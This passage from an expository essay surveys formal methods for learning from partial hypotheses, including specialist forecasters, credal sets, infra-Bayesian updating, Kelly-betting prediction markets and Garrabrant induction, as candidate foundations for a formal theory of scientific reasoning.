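The barometer and cloud rules have a total weight of 0.667 both before and after the rain, so weight moves only among the specialists that gave a forecast. If only the cloud and sea-breeze rules apply the next day, and they forecast rain with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, the combined forecast is 0.74. This is closer to 0.9 because the cloud rule lost weight the day before.

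It takes only a few lines to prove that this works. Take a specialist with a starting weight of $w$. On round $t$, let $x_t$ be the probability that it gave to the outcome and $q_t$ the probability that the combined forecast gave. Its weight after many rounds is

$$w \times \prod_t \frac{x_t}{q_t}$$

where the product covers only the rounds on which it gave a forecast. No weight can exceed 1, so the product is at most $1/w$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

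$$\sum_t -\ln q_t \;\le\; \sum_t -\ln x_t + \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

On the rounds when a specialist gives a forecast, the total log loss of the combined forecast therefore exceeds that specialist's by at most $\ln(1/w)$. With three equally weighted specialists, the excess is at most 1.1 nats. Bayesian mixtures have the same guarantee, except that theirs covers every round. Freund and colleagues also prove a version that compares the algorithm with any fixed mixture of specialists. Both versions hold even if an opponent chooses the data, as the guarantee for Bayesian mixtures does, and even if the opponent also chooses which specialists abstain.

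The guarantee is weak for a specialist that rarely forecasts. With a million equally weighted specialists, the excess loss could be as much as 13.8 nats. This is trivial when spread over 10,000 forecasts, but over ten forecasts it is 1.4 nats each, twice the loss from answering 50% every time.

### Filling the gaps

A Bayesian might prefer to turn each rule into a full hypothesis by filling its gaps with something neutral, such as a fair coin. Suppose a machine prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. One rule is that every odd-numbered bit is 1, and the other is that every even-numbered bit is 0. If the rules are specialists, exactly one of them forecasts each bit, and the combined forecast is perfect from the start.

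If fair coins fill the gaps instead, and each hypothesis has a prior of 0.5, the Bayesian gives the first bit a 0.75 probability of being 1. The odd-bit hypothesis predicted the 1 with certainty, so its posterior rises to 2/3, and the Bayesian gives the second bit a 2/3 probability of being 0. The even-bit hypothesis predicted that 0 with certainty, so both posteriors return to 0.5. The two rules together predict every bit correctly, but the forecasts alternate between 0.75 and 2/3 for as long as the machine runs, because each hypothesis loses on its coin tosses the probability it gains from its rule.

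The Bayesian could add the hypothesis that both rules are true, which would soon have most of the posterior probability. That is easy with two rules, but with ten rival rules for each of thirty subjects there are 300 rules and $10^{30}$ combinations. Freund and colleagues use specialists to avoid this kind of growth. They treat each member of a huge set of forecasters as a team of specialists, only one of which makes a prediction at a time.

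The specialist algorithm does become a case of Bayes' rule, however, if we fill the gaps by assigning the combined forecast to every specialist that abstains. In the weather example, the sea-breeze rule would then give rain a probability of 0.6. The average of all three forecasts is still 0.6, so Bayes' rule multiplies the sea-breeze rule's weight by 0.6 / 0.6, or 1, and changes the other two weights exactly as in the table. The same is true on every round, because adding forecasts equal to an average doesn't change the average.

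So a Bayesian can accept the whole method as ordinary updating on full hypotheses, but it is hard to see these hypotheses as anyone's view of the weather. On a day when the sea-breeze rule doesn't apply, the hypothesis built from it gets a filler probability of 0.6 only because two unrelated rules happened to average 0.6. If someone adds a fourth rule about humidity, that hypothesis will give different probabilities, although nobody has changed their mind about sea breezes.

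### Whether a weight is a credence

Freund and colleagues make no probabilistic assumptions, and they say that their "posterior" is therefore just a list of numbers that the algorithm uses. Reading a weight as a credence in the truth of a specialist's rule would give absurd results. If only one specialist ever forecasts frost, the combined forecast for frost always equals its own, so its multiplier is always 1. Its weight is still 1/3 after a thousand forecasts, whether they were perfect or terrible. This doesn't harm the predictions, since no other specialist forecasts frost, but a person's confidence in the rule should be very different in the two cases.

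The weights also sum to 1, so two rules that are both exactly right can't both have a weight above 0.5. A weight measures how well a specialist has done compared with others that gave forecasts on the same occasions. If the models pool their forecasts, the specialist algorithm is thus a good answer to Ngo's request for a set of models with low combined loss. It doesn't provide the separate credences in compatible theories that he also wants.

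Another limitation of specialists is that any forecast they give must be complete. Suppose each observation is a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and someone has noticed that the next one is always odd. This rule is useful, but a specialist that used it would also have to decide how to divide the probability between 1 and 3.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions. It represents a belief that fixes some probabilities and leaves others open. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 allows only four of the 16 possible four-bit strings: 0000, 0010, 1000 and 1010. Its credal set contains every distribution that gives these four strings a total probability of 1. One gives 1010 a probability of 1, and another gives each of the four strings a probability of 1/4. In every distribution in the set, the fourth bit is 0 with probability 1, but the probability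 that the third bit is 1 can be anything from 0 to 1.

The gardener who reserved some credence for unlisted varieties was already using a set like this, because those varieties could have any germination rate. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, to distinguish it from quantifiable uncertainty.

Mathematicians usually require a credal set to be convex, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member. Some partial hypotheses can't be expressed this way, such as the hypothesis that rain and wind are independent. They are independent if wet and windy weather is certain, and also if dry and calm weather is certain, because neither rain nor wind can vary. But in an equal mixture of these two distributions, rain and wind are perfectly correlated. Every distribution over the four combinations of wet or dry and windy or calm is a mixture of distributions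 that each make one combination certain. The smallest convex set containing all the independent distributions therefore contains every distribution, so it doesn't rule anything out.

Credal sets are also useful to people who have no objection to Bayesian updating. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses them for machine learning systems that have to work on data from a different source than their training data. Researchers infer a credal set from several training sets, then prove limits on the system's errors for every distribution in the set.

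### What a forecaster can learn from incomplete models

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has done much of the work on learning with such sets. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) calls a convex set of distributions over infinite sequences of observations an incomplete model. Kosoy proves that for any finite or countably infinite list of these models, there is a single forecasting method whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true process satisfies.

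Suppose bits arrive in pairs, and the second bit of each pair copies the first. The first bits might come from a process too complicated to describe. As long as "the second bit copies the first" is on the list, the forecaster's probability of a match will approach 1, both for the next pair and for a pair any fixed number of steps ahead. A Bayesian has the corresponding guarantee only if the list also contains the process that produces the first bits.

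The proof uses imaginary gamblers who bet against the forecaster. Suppose that under a model, the chance of rain is at least 0.7, but the forecast is 0.5. A gambler who believes the model can pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and the expected profit is at least 20p under every distribution in the model. A bet like this exists whenever a forecast lies outside a convex set, because a flat boundary can separate the two. Kosoy shows that the forecaster can always set its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group make no profit. This limits what each of them can win, so the forecasts can't stay outside a true model forever.

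In some cases Kosoy's method reduces to specialists. Someone who only wants to predict the next bit could treat the copying rule as a specialist that abstains on every first bit. But the method also covers the rule that the next observation is odd, and claims about noise. If a faulty sensor with three possible readings gives a uniformly random one 30% of the time, each reading must have a probability of at least 0.1. That lower bound is an incomplete model, and it holds whatever the sensor is pointing at.

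The theorem is about the long run and gives no rate at which the forecasts improve. Kosoy also sets aside how much computation the method would need. The forecasts converge in a weaker sense than a Bayesian's do when the true hypothesis is on the list. Still, this is probably the clearest proof that a reasoner can learn from a list of partial hypotheses without having a correct full hypothesis, and without dividing a prior among hypotheses that can be true together.

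### Acting on the worst case

A person with only a credal set can't choose the action with the highest expected reward, because the expected reward is different for each member of the set. In their series *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, begun in 2020, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy judge each action by its lowest expected reward over the set and choose the action for which this is highest. They call the theory infra-Bayesianism, and call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution "Murphy". They are interested in artificial agents that have to learn about the whole world but can't contain a complete description of it, because they are part of it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* also presents the theory as a response to the problem that an agent's initial hypotheses can't include the true environment.

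Diffractor and Vanessa show that the obvious way to update a credal set, applying Bayes' rule to each member separately, can make people abandon good plans. In their example, you see the result of a fair coin toss and then say "heads" or "tails". The environment is either COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and you have no idea how likely each is.

| Coin | You say | Reward in COPY | Reward in REVERSE HEADS |
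|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | heads | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | tails | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | tails | 1 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, saying "tails" is clearly the better choice, because it helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. If you also plan to say "tails" when it lands heads, your expected reward is 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.5. If you plan to say "heads" when it lands heads, your expected reward is 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.25. If you can't choose at random, the plan with the best worst case is therefore to always say "tails".

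Now the coin lands heads. This had a probability of 0.5 in both environments, so Bayes' rule leaves both unchanged. Saying "heads" and saying "tails" now each have a worst case of 0. You no longer have a reason to stick to your plan, even though you had already planned for the coin landing heads.

The infra-Bayesian rule fixes this by keeping a record of the reward you would have expected if the coin had landed tails. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair $(m, b)$. Here $m$ gives a weight to each possible history, and $b$ is a constant, initially 0. If $r(h)$ is the reward in history $h$, the value of a plan is

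$$\sum_h m(h)\, r(h) + b$$

After an observation, the rule adds to $b$ the expected reward from every history that the observation has ruled out, then sets $m$ to 0 for those histories. It then rescales the whole set, which doesn't change which plan is best. In the example, $b$ becomes 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Before rescaling, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These values are the same as before the toss, so you say "tails" as planned.

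If the set has only one member, the constant is the same for every action and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, so infra-Bayesianism is new mostly in combining the rule with a theory of learning.

A philosophical drawback of this rule is that what you believe after seeing heads depends on what you would have done and gained if the coin had landed tails. Vassend argued that practical interests affect the probabilities of false hypotheses, and here they affect the updating rule itself. This may not bother someone deciding how to act, but a scientist who only wants to know how well the evidence supports a theory has no rewards to put into the formula.

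### Results from 2025 and 2026

The theory originally had few results on how quickly an agent could learn, but Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove several in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. In their setting, an agent chooses an action on each round and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to each action, and is true if the actual distribution always lies in the set for the chosen action. Within these sets, the distribution can vary in any way, including in response to the agent's past choices. Several models can be true at once.

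Suppose one model guarantees an average reward of at least 0.6 from one action, and another guarantees at least 0.7 from a different action. If both are true, an agent that learns successfully will eventually average about 0.7 or better. Appel and Kosoy measure regret as the gap between the total reward a true model guarantees and the total the agent receives. For environments that move between a limited number of states, the best earlier bound on regret grew as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes, and theirs grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$. Ignoring other factors, this lowers the bound on the average shortfall after a million episodes from 0.01 to 0.001.

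They also give an explicit forecasting method, again based on a betting market. On each round, they measure the error as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the forecast and the nearest distribution that a true model allows. With 1,000 models on the list, there is a 99% chance that these errors sum to no more than about 12, however many rounds there are. This is close to what a Bayesian can achieve with 1,000 full hypotheses when one of them is true. The models start with equal shares of half the market's money, but since several models can be true, these shares, like the specialists' weights, are not credences.

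In their proof, Appel and Kosoy replace each model with a less complete one that recommends a single action in each state, sets a minimum for how well that action turns out, and allows anything to happen after any other action. An agent that does well by the standards of these simpler models also does well by the standards of the originals. So an agent can do well even if it considers only hypotheses that don't predict what happens after most of the actions it could take. However, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can match it.

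Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only small problems with a finite number of outcomes and single-step decisions. When its set had only one member, the agent behaved identically to an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test environments, as the theory predicts.

### Dilation

A common objection to credal sets is that learning something can make a belief less precise, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose you toss a fair coin and a friend tosses another coin whose chance of heads, $y$, could be anything from 0 to 1. Your credence that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 0.5. A third person looks at both coins and tells you that they match. For each value of $y$, the probability that your coin landed heads is now

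$$\frac{0.5\,y}{0.5\,y + 0.5\,(1 - y)} = y$$

which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the third person had instead told you that the coins don't match, the probability would be $1 - y$, which could also be anything. So you know in advance that whichever answer you hear, a precise credence will turn into complete ignorance.

This can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose you can buy a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before you hear about the match, the ticket has an expected profit of 10p. Afterwards, if you update each distribution separately, its worst-case expectation is a loss of 40p, so you refuse it. You would therefore pay up to 10p beforehand to avoid hearing the answer.

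Defenders of credal sets can reply that the wider range is correct. Once you know that the coins match, a bet on the fair coin is also a bet on the other coin, about which you know nothing. A Bayesian avoids the problem only by assuming an average value for $y$. If that average is 0.5, the Bayesian's credence stays at 0.5, but nothing in the example supports that choice of average.

The infra-Bayesian rule gives a better reply to the problem with the ticket. Suppose you planned to buy it whatever you heard, and you hear that the coins match. If you buy, the worth of the plan is

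$$0.5\,(y - 0.4) + 0.5\,(1 - y - 0.4) = 0.1$$

for every value of $y$. The second term is the profit you would have expected if the coins hadn't matched, and it cancels out the uncertainty in the first. If you refuse, only the second term is left, and in the worst case it is −0.2. You therefore buy the ticket, and have no reason to avoid the information. But this rescues the decision, not the credence. If somebody asks how likely it is that the fair coin landed heads, the only answer is still "between 0 and 1".

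### Caution

Another objection is that someone who always prepares for the worst will miss good opportunities. Aryal and colleagues describe two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change on every play, for unknown reasons. An infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine because it guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The agent keeps playing it even if the first machine does better a thousand times in a row. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because an opponent might be making the first machine look attractive, but it would be foolish with ordinary slot machines.

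The usual reply is that an infra-Bayesian should have many hypotheses. An agent can put ordinary weights on several credal sets and assume the worst only within each one. If one of its hypotheses is that each machine has a fixed chance of paying out, it can learn this and exploit it. Appel and Kosoy's results support this reply, since their agent eventually does about as well as the most favourable true model on its list guarantees. But the agent's caution then depends on which hypotheses it was given.

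Aryal and colleagues used another simulation to measure how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One machine gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents don't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the machine that gives rewards more often can also produce a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with one. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with one that knows everything about the world.

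| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 for risky | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the large losses of the Bayesian with the wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds it plays the worse machine almost every time. The comparison rather favors infra-Bayesianism, because the losing Bayesian's prior was so badly wrong. The results imply that in a risky world the dangerous machine has a 1% chance of a large loss on each play, for an average loss of about 10. A Bayesian agent that knew which machine paid more would therefore avoid the dangerous one if its credence in a risky world was above 0.04. A Bayesian with a prior of 0.05 on a risky world would be about as cautious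 as the infra-Bayesian agent and would give up as much in a safe world. The credal set lets an agent be cautious without having to choose that prior.

### Claims that are only nearly true

The most serious objection for Ngo's purposes is that these methods still require a hypothesis to be strictly true. Suppose the even-numbered bits are 0 except for about one in a thousand. Every distribution in the credal set for "every even-numbered bit is 0" gives the first exception a probability of 0, so that exception rules the hypothesis out, and Kosoy's theorem no longer guarantees anything about it. General relativity would have the same problem if physicists included it as an exact claim. Specialists are less strict, because a rule that gives 0.99 instead of 1 can keep some weight after a mistake, and the guarantee about its loss does not require it to be true.

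One reply is to make the set larger. "Each even-numbered bit has a probability of at least 0.99 of being 0, whatever came before" is strictly true of this sequence if the exceptions are random. Appel and Kosoy do something similar for technical reasons. To handle an infinite list of models, they choose finitely many and "fatten" each one by adding every distribution within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it. This adds at most $8T\varepsilon^2$ to their bound on the total error over $T$ rounds, which is only 8 for 10,000 rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

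This tolerance is like the one for the Earth's radius, but it avoids Vassend's objection that approximately true hypotheses aren't rivals, because incomplete models don't have to be rivals. A forecaster can list the same theory with tolerances of 1%, 5% and 20%, and if the last two are true, Kosoy's forecasts will converge to both, and so to the tighter one. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to pick the right tolerance in advance. They also don't need to know exactly where a theory breaks down, because the list can include versions that apply only below various speeds and allow anything above them. Doubling the length of the list adds only about 0.7 to Appel and Kosoy's bound on the total error, though it takes much more computation.

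Claims about different theories, such as the accuracy of Newton's theory and of general relativity for Mercury's orbit, can also go on one list without competing for probability. But the method still cannot combine tolerances for different quantities into a single measure of how close either theory is to the truth.

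## Markets of betting algorithms as a model of science

Kosoy used imaginary gamblers to prove that a forecaster can learn from incomplete models. In Garrabrant induction, the reasoner consists entirely of betting algorithms. They trade claims with one another, and the prices are the reasoner's credences. Ngo once criticised the method for assigning credences to propositions, but by 2026 he considered it a major step towards a formal theory of science. He now thinks the algorithms resemble scientific theories and the money they make resembles a degree of truth.

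### A market with two traders

A simpler market shows how money can do the work of a posterior. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. Trader A has £60 and a credence of 0.8 in rain, while trader B has £40 and a credence of 0.3. A expects to profit from buying tickets at any price below 80p, but a trader that stakes everything on each favourable bet goes bankrupt the first time it loses. The Kelly rule is to stake the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which also gives the fastest growth in the long run. If a trader's credence is $p$ and the price is $m$, that fraction is

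$$\frac{p-m}{1-m}\ \text{ on rain, if } p>m, \qquad\qquad \frac{m-p}{m}\ \text{ on no rain, if } p<m$$

At a price of 60p, both traders stake half their wealth. A spends £30 on 50 tickets for rain. B spends £20, at 40p each, on 50 tickets that pay £1 if it stays dry. Their combined £50 covers the payout whether or not it rains. At any other price, the two traders would want different numbers of tickets.

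| Trader | Wealth before | Credence in rain | Wealth if it rains | Wealth if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £60 | 0.8 | £80 | £30 |
| B | £40 | 0.3 | £20 | £70 |

The price is the average of the two credences, weighted by wealth: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, or 60p. Rain multiplies A's wealth by 0.8 / 0.6 and B's by 0.3 / 0.6, so A ends up with 80% of the money and B with 20%. These shares equal the posteriors of a Bayesian who started with priors of 0.6 and 0.4 in two hypotheses that gave rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. If the traders have the same credences the next day, the price will be 70p.

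Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that both results hold for any number of traders. In one simulation, they gave 100 traders equal wealth and random, unchanging credences in an event, which happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. Traders with credences near 2/3 were then the richest, and the distribution of wealth almost perfectly matched the posterior of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. The market also has the same log loss guarantee as a Bayesian mixture in which each trader's prior weight is their starting share of the wealth.

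If every trader bets on everything by the Kelly rule, the market does Bayesian updating with money in place of probability. But a trader whose credence equals the price stakes nothing and keeps its wealth, just as a forecaster that abstains keeps its weight in the specialist algorithm. Between these cases, a trader can stake a fraction $\lambda$ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to staking the full Kelly amount with a credence of $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)m$, a weighted average of the trader's own credence $p$ and the market price $m$.

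### Prices for unproved claims

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their market to handle uncertainty about mathematics, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require anyone to be at least as confident of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit can't be expected to comply, and a credence of about 10% seems much more reasonable.

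In the market, every sentence of a formal language is an asset, and each share is worth £1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If a share costs 10p on day $n$, the reasoner's credence in the sentence that day is 0.1. Meanwhile, a separate process looks for proofs and keeps a growing list of theorems.

A trader is an algorithm that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices so far. The algorithm must produce the strategy for day $n$ in time bounded by a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$, which excludes algorithms that need $2^n$ steps.

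The orders must also change continuously with the prices. The sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50p" shows why. At 40p it is true and traders can profit by buying it, while at 60p it is false and they can profit by selling it. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50p would trade at every price. If its orders change continuously, there must be a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells.

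Here, a world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on a given day if it agrees with all the theorems on the list and obeys the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50p, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked no more than £5 and then gains 50p a day forever. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

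Traders can also make money on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B is provable. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20p and ten of B at 30p spends £5, but the shares are worth at least £10 in every plausible world. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, a market that paid out only on proofs would estimate only whether sentences are provable. An undecidable sentence and its negation would both be worthless. Garrabrant induction instead values shares in plausible worlds, so it can give both sentences positive prices that sum to £1 in the long run.

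Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other good properties from the criterion. The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices obey the probability axioms. Prices also come to reflect patterns before the proofs are available. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. For each input $n$, running the program would prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2, but this might take a billion days. The price of that claim on day $n$ still approaches £1 as $n$ grows, because otherwise a trader could keep buying such claims cheaply.

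### Finding the prices

To produce such a market, the algorithm numbers all the polynomial-time traders and lets trader $k$ start on day $k$. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of £1, £2, £3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world. It then multiplies the orders of trader $k$'s copy with budget £$b$ by $2^{-k-b}$ and adds up all the orders to get one strategy.

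Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined strategy makes almost no profit. If there were only one sentence and the combined order at price $p$ was to buy $0.6 - p$ shares, the right price would be £0.60, where the order is zero. With many sentences, the algorithm has to find all the prices at once. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined strategy would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between £0 and £1. Because the orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined strategy, if it trades at all, buys only at £1 and sells only at £0, so it can't profit in any world. A computer can search for prices close enough to these that the profit on day $n$ is at most $2^{-n}$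 pounds.

The combined strategy therefore earns less than £1 over all time. If one trader could exploit the market, at least one of its copies would gain without limit. The other copies could lose a weighted total of at most £2, so the combined strategy would also gain without limit, which contradicts the £1 limit.

This proof shows that such a market exists but does not give a practical method. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can work out in advance how long each theorem's price will take to get close to £1.

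### Traders as theories

In *Towards a formal scientific epistemology*, Ngo imagines applying the same algorithm to claims about a stream of observations instead of to theorems. At any time, most traders have not yet entered the market, just as most scientific theories have not yet occurred to anyone. A trader doesn't have to bet on everything, so it can concentrate on a few surprising claims. Traders aren't mutually exclusive, so an ideal reasoner could have many of them working on different subjects.

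A market of betting algorithms deals with several of the difficulties that partial hypotheses cause for Bayes' rule. A trader based on the conservation of energy doesn't have to predict the half-life of tritium. The market gives credences to claims such as "the next electron will have less than this much energy", but theories have wealth instead of credences, so nobody has to state the probability that Newton's theory is exactly true. The catch-all hypothesis doesn't need a likelihood either, because prices depend only on traders already in the market.

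Ngo thinks the method can't serve as a theory of science until it gives credit for old evidence, distinguishes traders from models, includes a way to modify traders, and distinguishes wealth from truth.

### Old evidence

Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over 50 years when Einstein explained it with general relativity. Physicists counted this as strong support for his theory, but it is hard to see how a Bayesian could. If $E$ is the observed orbit and scientists are already certain of it, then $P(E)$ and $P(E \mid H)$ are both 1, so

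$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} = P(H)$$

and the orbit makes no difference to the credence in general relativity. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in 1980, and it is now known as the problem of old evidence.

Bayesians usually reply by treating every hypothesis as if it had been proposed before anyone observed anything, so general relativity gets full credit for Mercury's orbit. In *Problem of Old Evidence*, the AI researcher Abram Demski objects that a cheat would get full credit too. His fictional Dr. Bad publishes a "theory of gravity" that only lists all planetary observations so far, and it fits them at least as well as Einstein's theory does.

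Under Solomonoff induction, the prior prevents Dr. Bad from gaining anything by copying observations into his program. Copying 1,000 bits makes the program about 1,000 bits longer, which divides its prior by $2^{1000}$ and multiplies its likelihood by at most the same factor. Einstein still gains a great deal, because a few equations account for many observations.

However, this works only if someone can measure the length of a theory. Ngo points out that scientists' theories are in their brains, and that even precise equations need auxiliary hypotheses, which can hide a lot of complexity. Demski adds that a length penalty can fail in mathematics. A program that calculates prime numbers is very short, so someone could hide one inside a supposedly new theory of the primes with almost no penalty. The penalty doesn't help in judging people either. If a forecasting site gave points for past events,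 newcomers could claim they would have predicted them all.

Demski also describes a puzzle from Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, about two agents testing whether a formula holds for every number. The weaker agent can't deduce the simple cases, so it looks them up, and each success makes the general claim more credible. The stronger agent deduces the simple cases and is certain of them from the start, so they provide no evidence and it has to pay to look up harder ones. Pretending that every hypothesis was present at the beginning doesn't help, because the old evidence is already in the prior.

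In Garrabrant induction, a new trader gets no credit for old evidence. Shares in Mercury's observed orbit already cost nearly £1, so there is almost no profit in buying them. This prevents Dr. Bad from getting credit for old evidence, but it also denies credit to a trader based on general relativity for explaining the orbit. Scientists give such explanations some credit, but less than they would give a successful prediction.

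| Method | Credit for old evidence | Protection against theories written to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | Full | Longer programs have lower priors |
| Garrabrant induction | None | Traders earn only from bets after they enter |
| Scientific practice | Some, but less than for advance predictions | Scientists judge whether the fit was contrived |

One could give a late trader some credit by rerunning the market as if it had traded from the start. But its bets would have changed the prices, and therefore every other trader's profits and later bets, so the whole history would have to be recalculated. Ngo suggests that traders might instead learn to be wary of competitors "from the future", as dealers in financial markets protect themselves against customers who may know more than they do. He admits that the details are tricky.

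Daniel Garber proposed another solution in 1983. A physicist in 1915 already knew Mercury's orbit, but did not know that general relativity implied it. Learning this could raise the physicist's credence in the theory. Later philosophers extended the idea to theories that make the old evidence probable rather than certain, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Garrabrant induction can at least represent what the physicist learned, because "general relativity implies this orbit" is a sentence with its own price. But Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method uses old evidence properly.

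### Traders that hold no model

Some traders make money without predicting anything about the world. If a share of "A" costs 60p and a share of "A or B" costs 50p, a trader can sell the first, buy the second and keep the 10p difference. It can't lose money, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. Such a trader helps to keep the prices consistent, but it isn't much like a scientific theory, because it doesn't predict whether A or B is true.

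There is no standard way to turn a theory's predictions into bets, and the choice of method can make a big difference to its wealth. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening each day, and a contract that pays £1 if it happens always costs 50p. A trader that uses the correct probability but stakes everything each day will probably be bankrupt within two days. One that wrongly estimates the probability at 55% but follows the Kelly rule will stake 10% of its wealth each day, and its wealth will grow by about 1.5% a day in the long run.

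Ngo expects most of the wealth to end up with traders whose models contain important insights that others lack. He would like a proof that almost all of it goes to traders who use a particular betting strategy, such as the Kelly rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues offer partial support, since a Kelly bettor eventually dominates any other kind of bettor with equal or higher log loss. But they warn that a Kelly bettor may also take money from bettors with lower log loss, which may make the market's forecasts worse.

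### Patching a theory

When Uranus deviated from its predicted orbit, astronomers in the 1840s kept Newton's theory and posited an unseen planet. Neptune was found close to where they expected. Nobody thought the revised theory had to build up its credibility from scratch, but in Garrabrant induction it might have to. A trader can adapt to its own trading history, but new traders enter in a fixed order, regardless of which earlier traders have succeeded, and inherit none of their credibility.

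Ngo suggests that successful traders could influence which traders come next, donate money to them, or invest in one another. A donation would resemble moving credence from a catch-all hypothesis to a new theory, except that the reserve wouldn't run out as long as the donor kept making money. A donation could also fund a bad patch to a theory. For example, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist. A trader that had funded the Vulcan hypothesis would have lost its money, which is roughly the right result. Ngo is unsure whether these additions are important or whether it was right to leave them out of the original method.

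### Wealth and truth

The hardest problem for Ngo's proposal is that traders compete for wealth, whereas one theory can be nearly true without making another less so. Suppose a trader with a mostly true theory has a wealth of 60, which is split equally among six traders with slightly different versions of the theory. Each now has a wealth of only 10, though its version is no less true than the original in any way that matters. One could add up the wealth of similar traders, but someone would have to decide which are similar enough, and the groups would still compete for wealth.

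It might be better to measure the factor by which a trader has multiplied its money. In a Kelly market, this factor is $e^{L_m - L_i}$, where $L_m$ is the market's total log loss and $L_i$ is the trader's, so starting a trader with less money doesn't change it. But it still measures only how much more accurate the trader is than the market. If prices already reflect that the Earth is round, a trader can't multiply its money by betting on it.

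Ngo also worries that contrarian traders could beat conformist ones that are more accurate overall. Suppose ten claims are all true, and nine of them cost 90p while the tenth costs 10p. A conformist whose credences match the prices makes nothing. A contrarian Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.8 in each claim is less accurate about nine of them, but multiplies its wealth by $(0.8/0.9)^9 \times (0.8/0.1)$, or about 2.8. The contrarian has the lower log loss, but someone who wants to be more accurate on most questions would prefer the conformist.

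In response, Ngo asks what a degree of truth is for. Theories still compete if truer ones get more influence over our actions, because only so many can control an action. He prefers to ask how far we should trust models compared with habits, intuitions and traditions. People sensibly stick to what has worked before when the best theories of a subject are poor, but they follow a theory that is very close to the truth even if the actions it implies seem strange. This fits how people use science, but it helps more with deciding when to trust a whole field's models than with judging how true each one is. Ngo also doesn't know how to define the difference between a trader that uses a model and one that doesn't.

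One reader of *Towards a formal scientific epistemology* raised the more basic objection that the traders' budgets in the published algorithm are arbitrary. The proof works for any numbering of the traders, and the numbering determines how much weight each one has. This alone might not be serious, because the priors in Solomonoff induction also depend on an arbitrary choice, that of programming language, and evidence eventually outweighs them. But the weights in Garrabrant's algorithm never change. The algorithm shrinks the orders of a trader that is short of money, but doesn't enlarge the orders of a rich one. A trader that always orders one share will still buy only one after a thousand successes. The link between success and influence is therefore weaker than in a Kelly market, and weaker than Ngo's argument requires.

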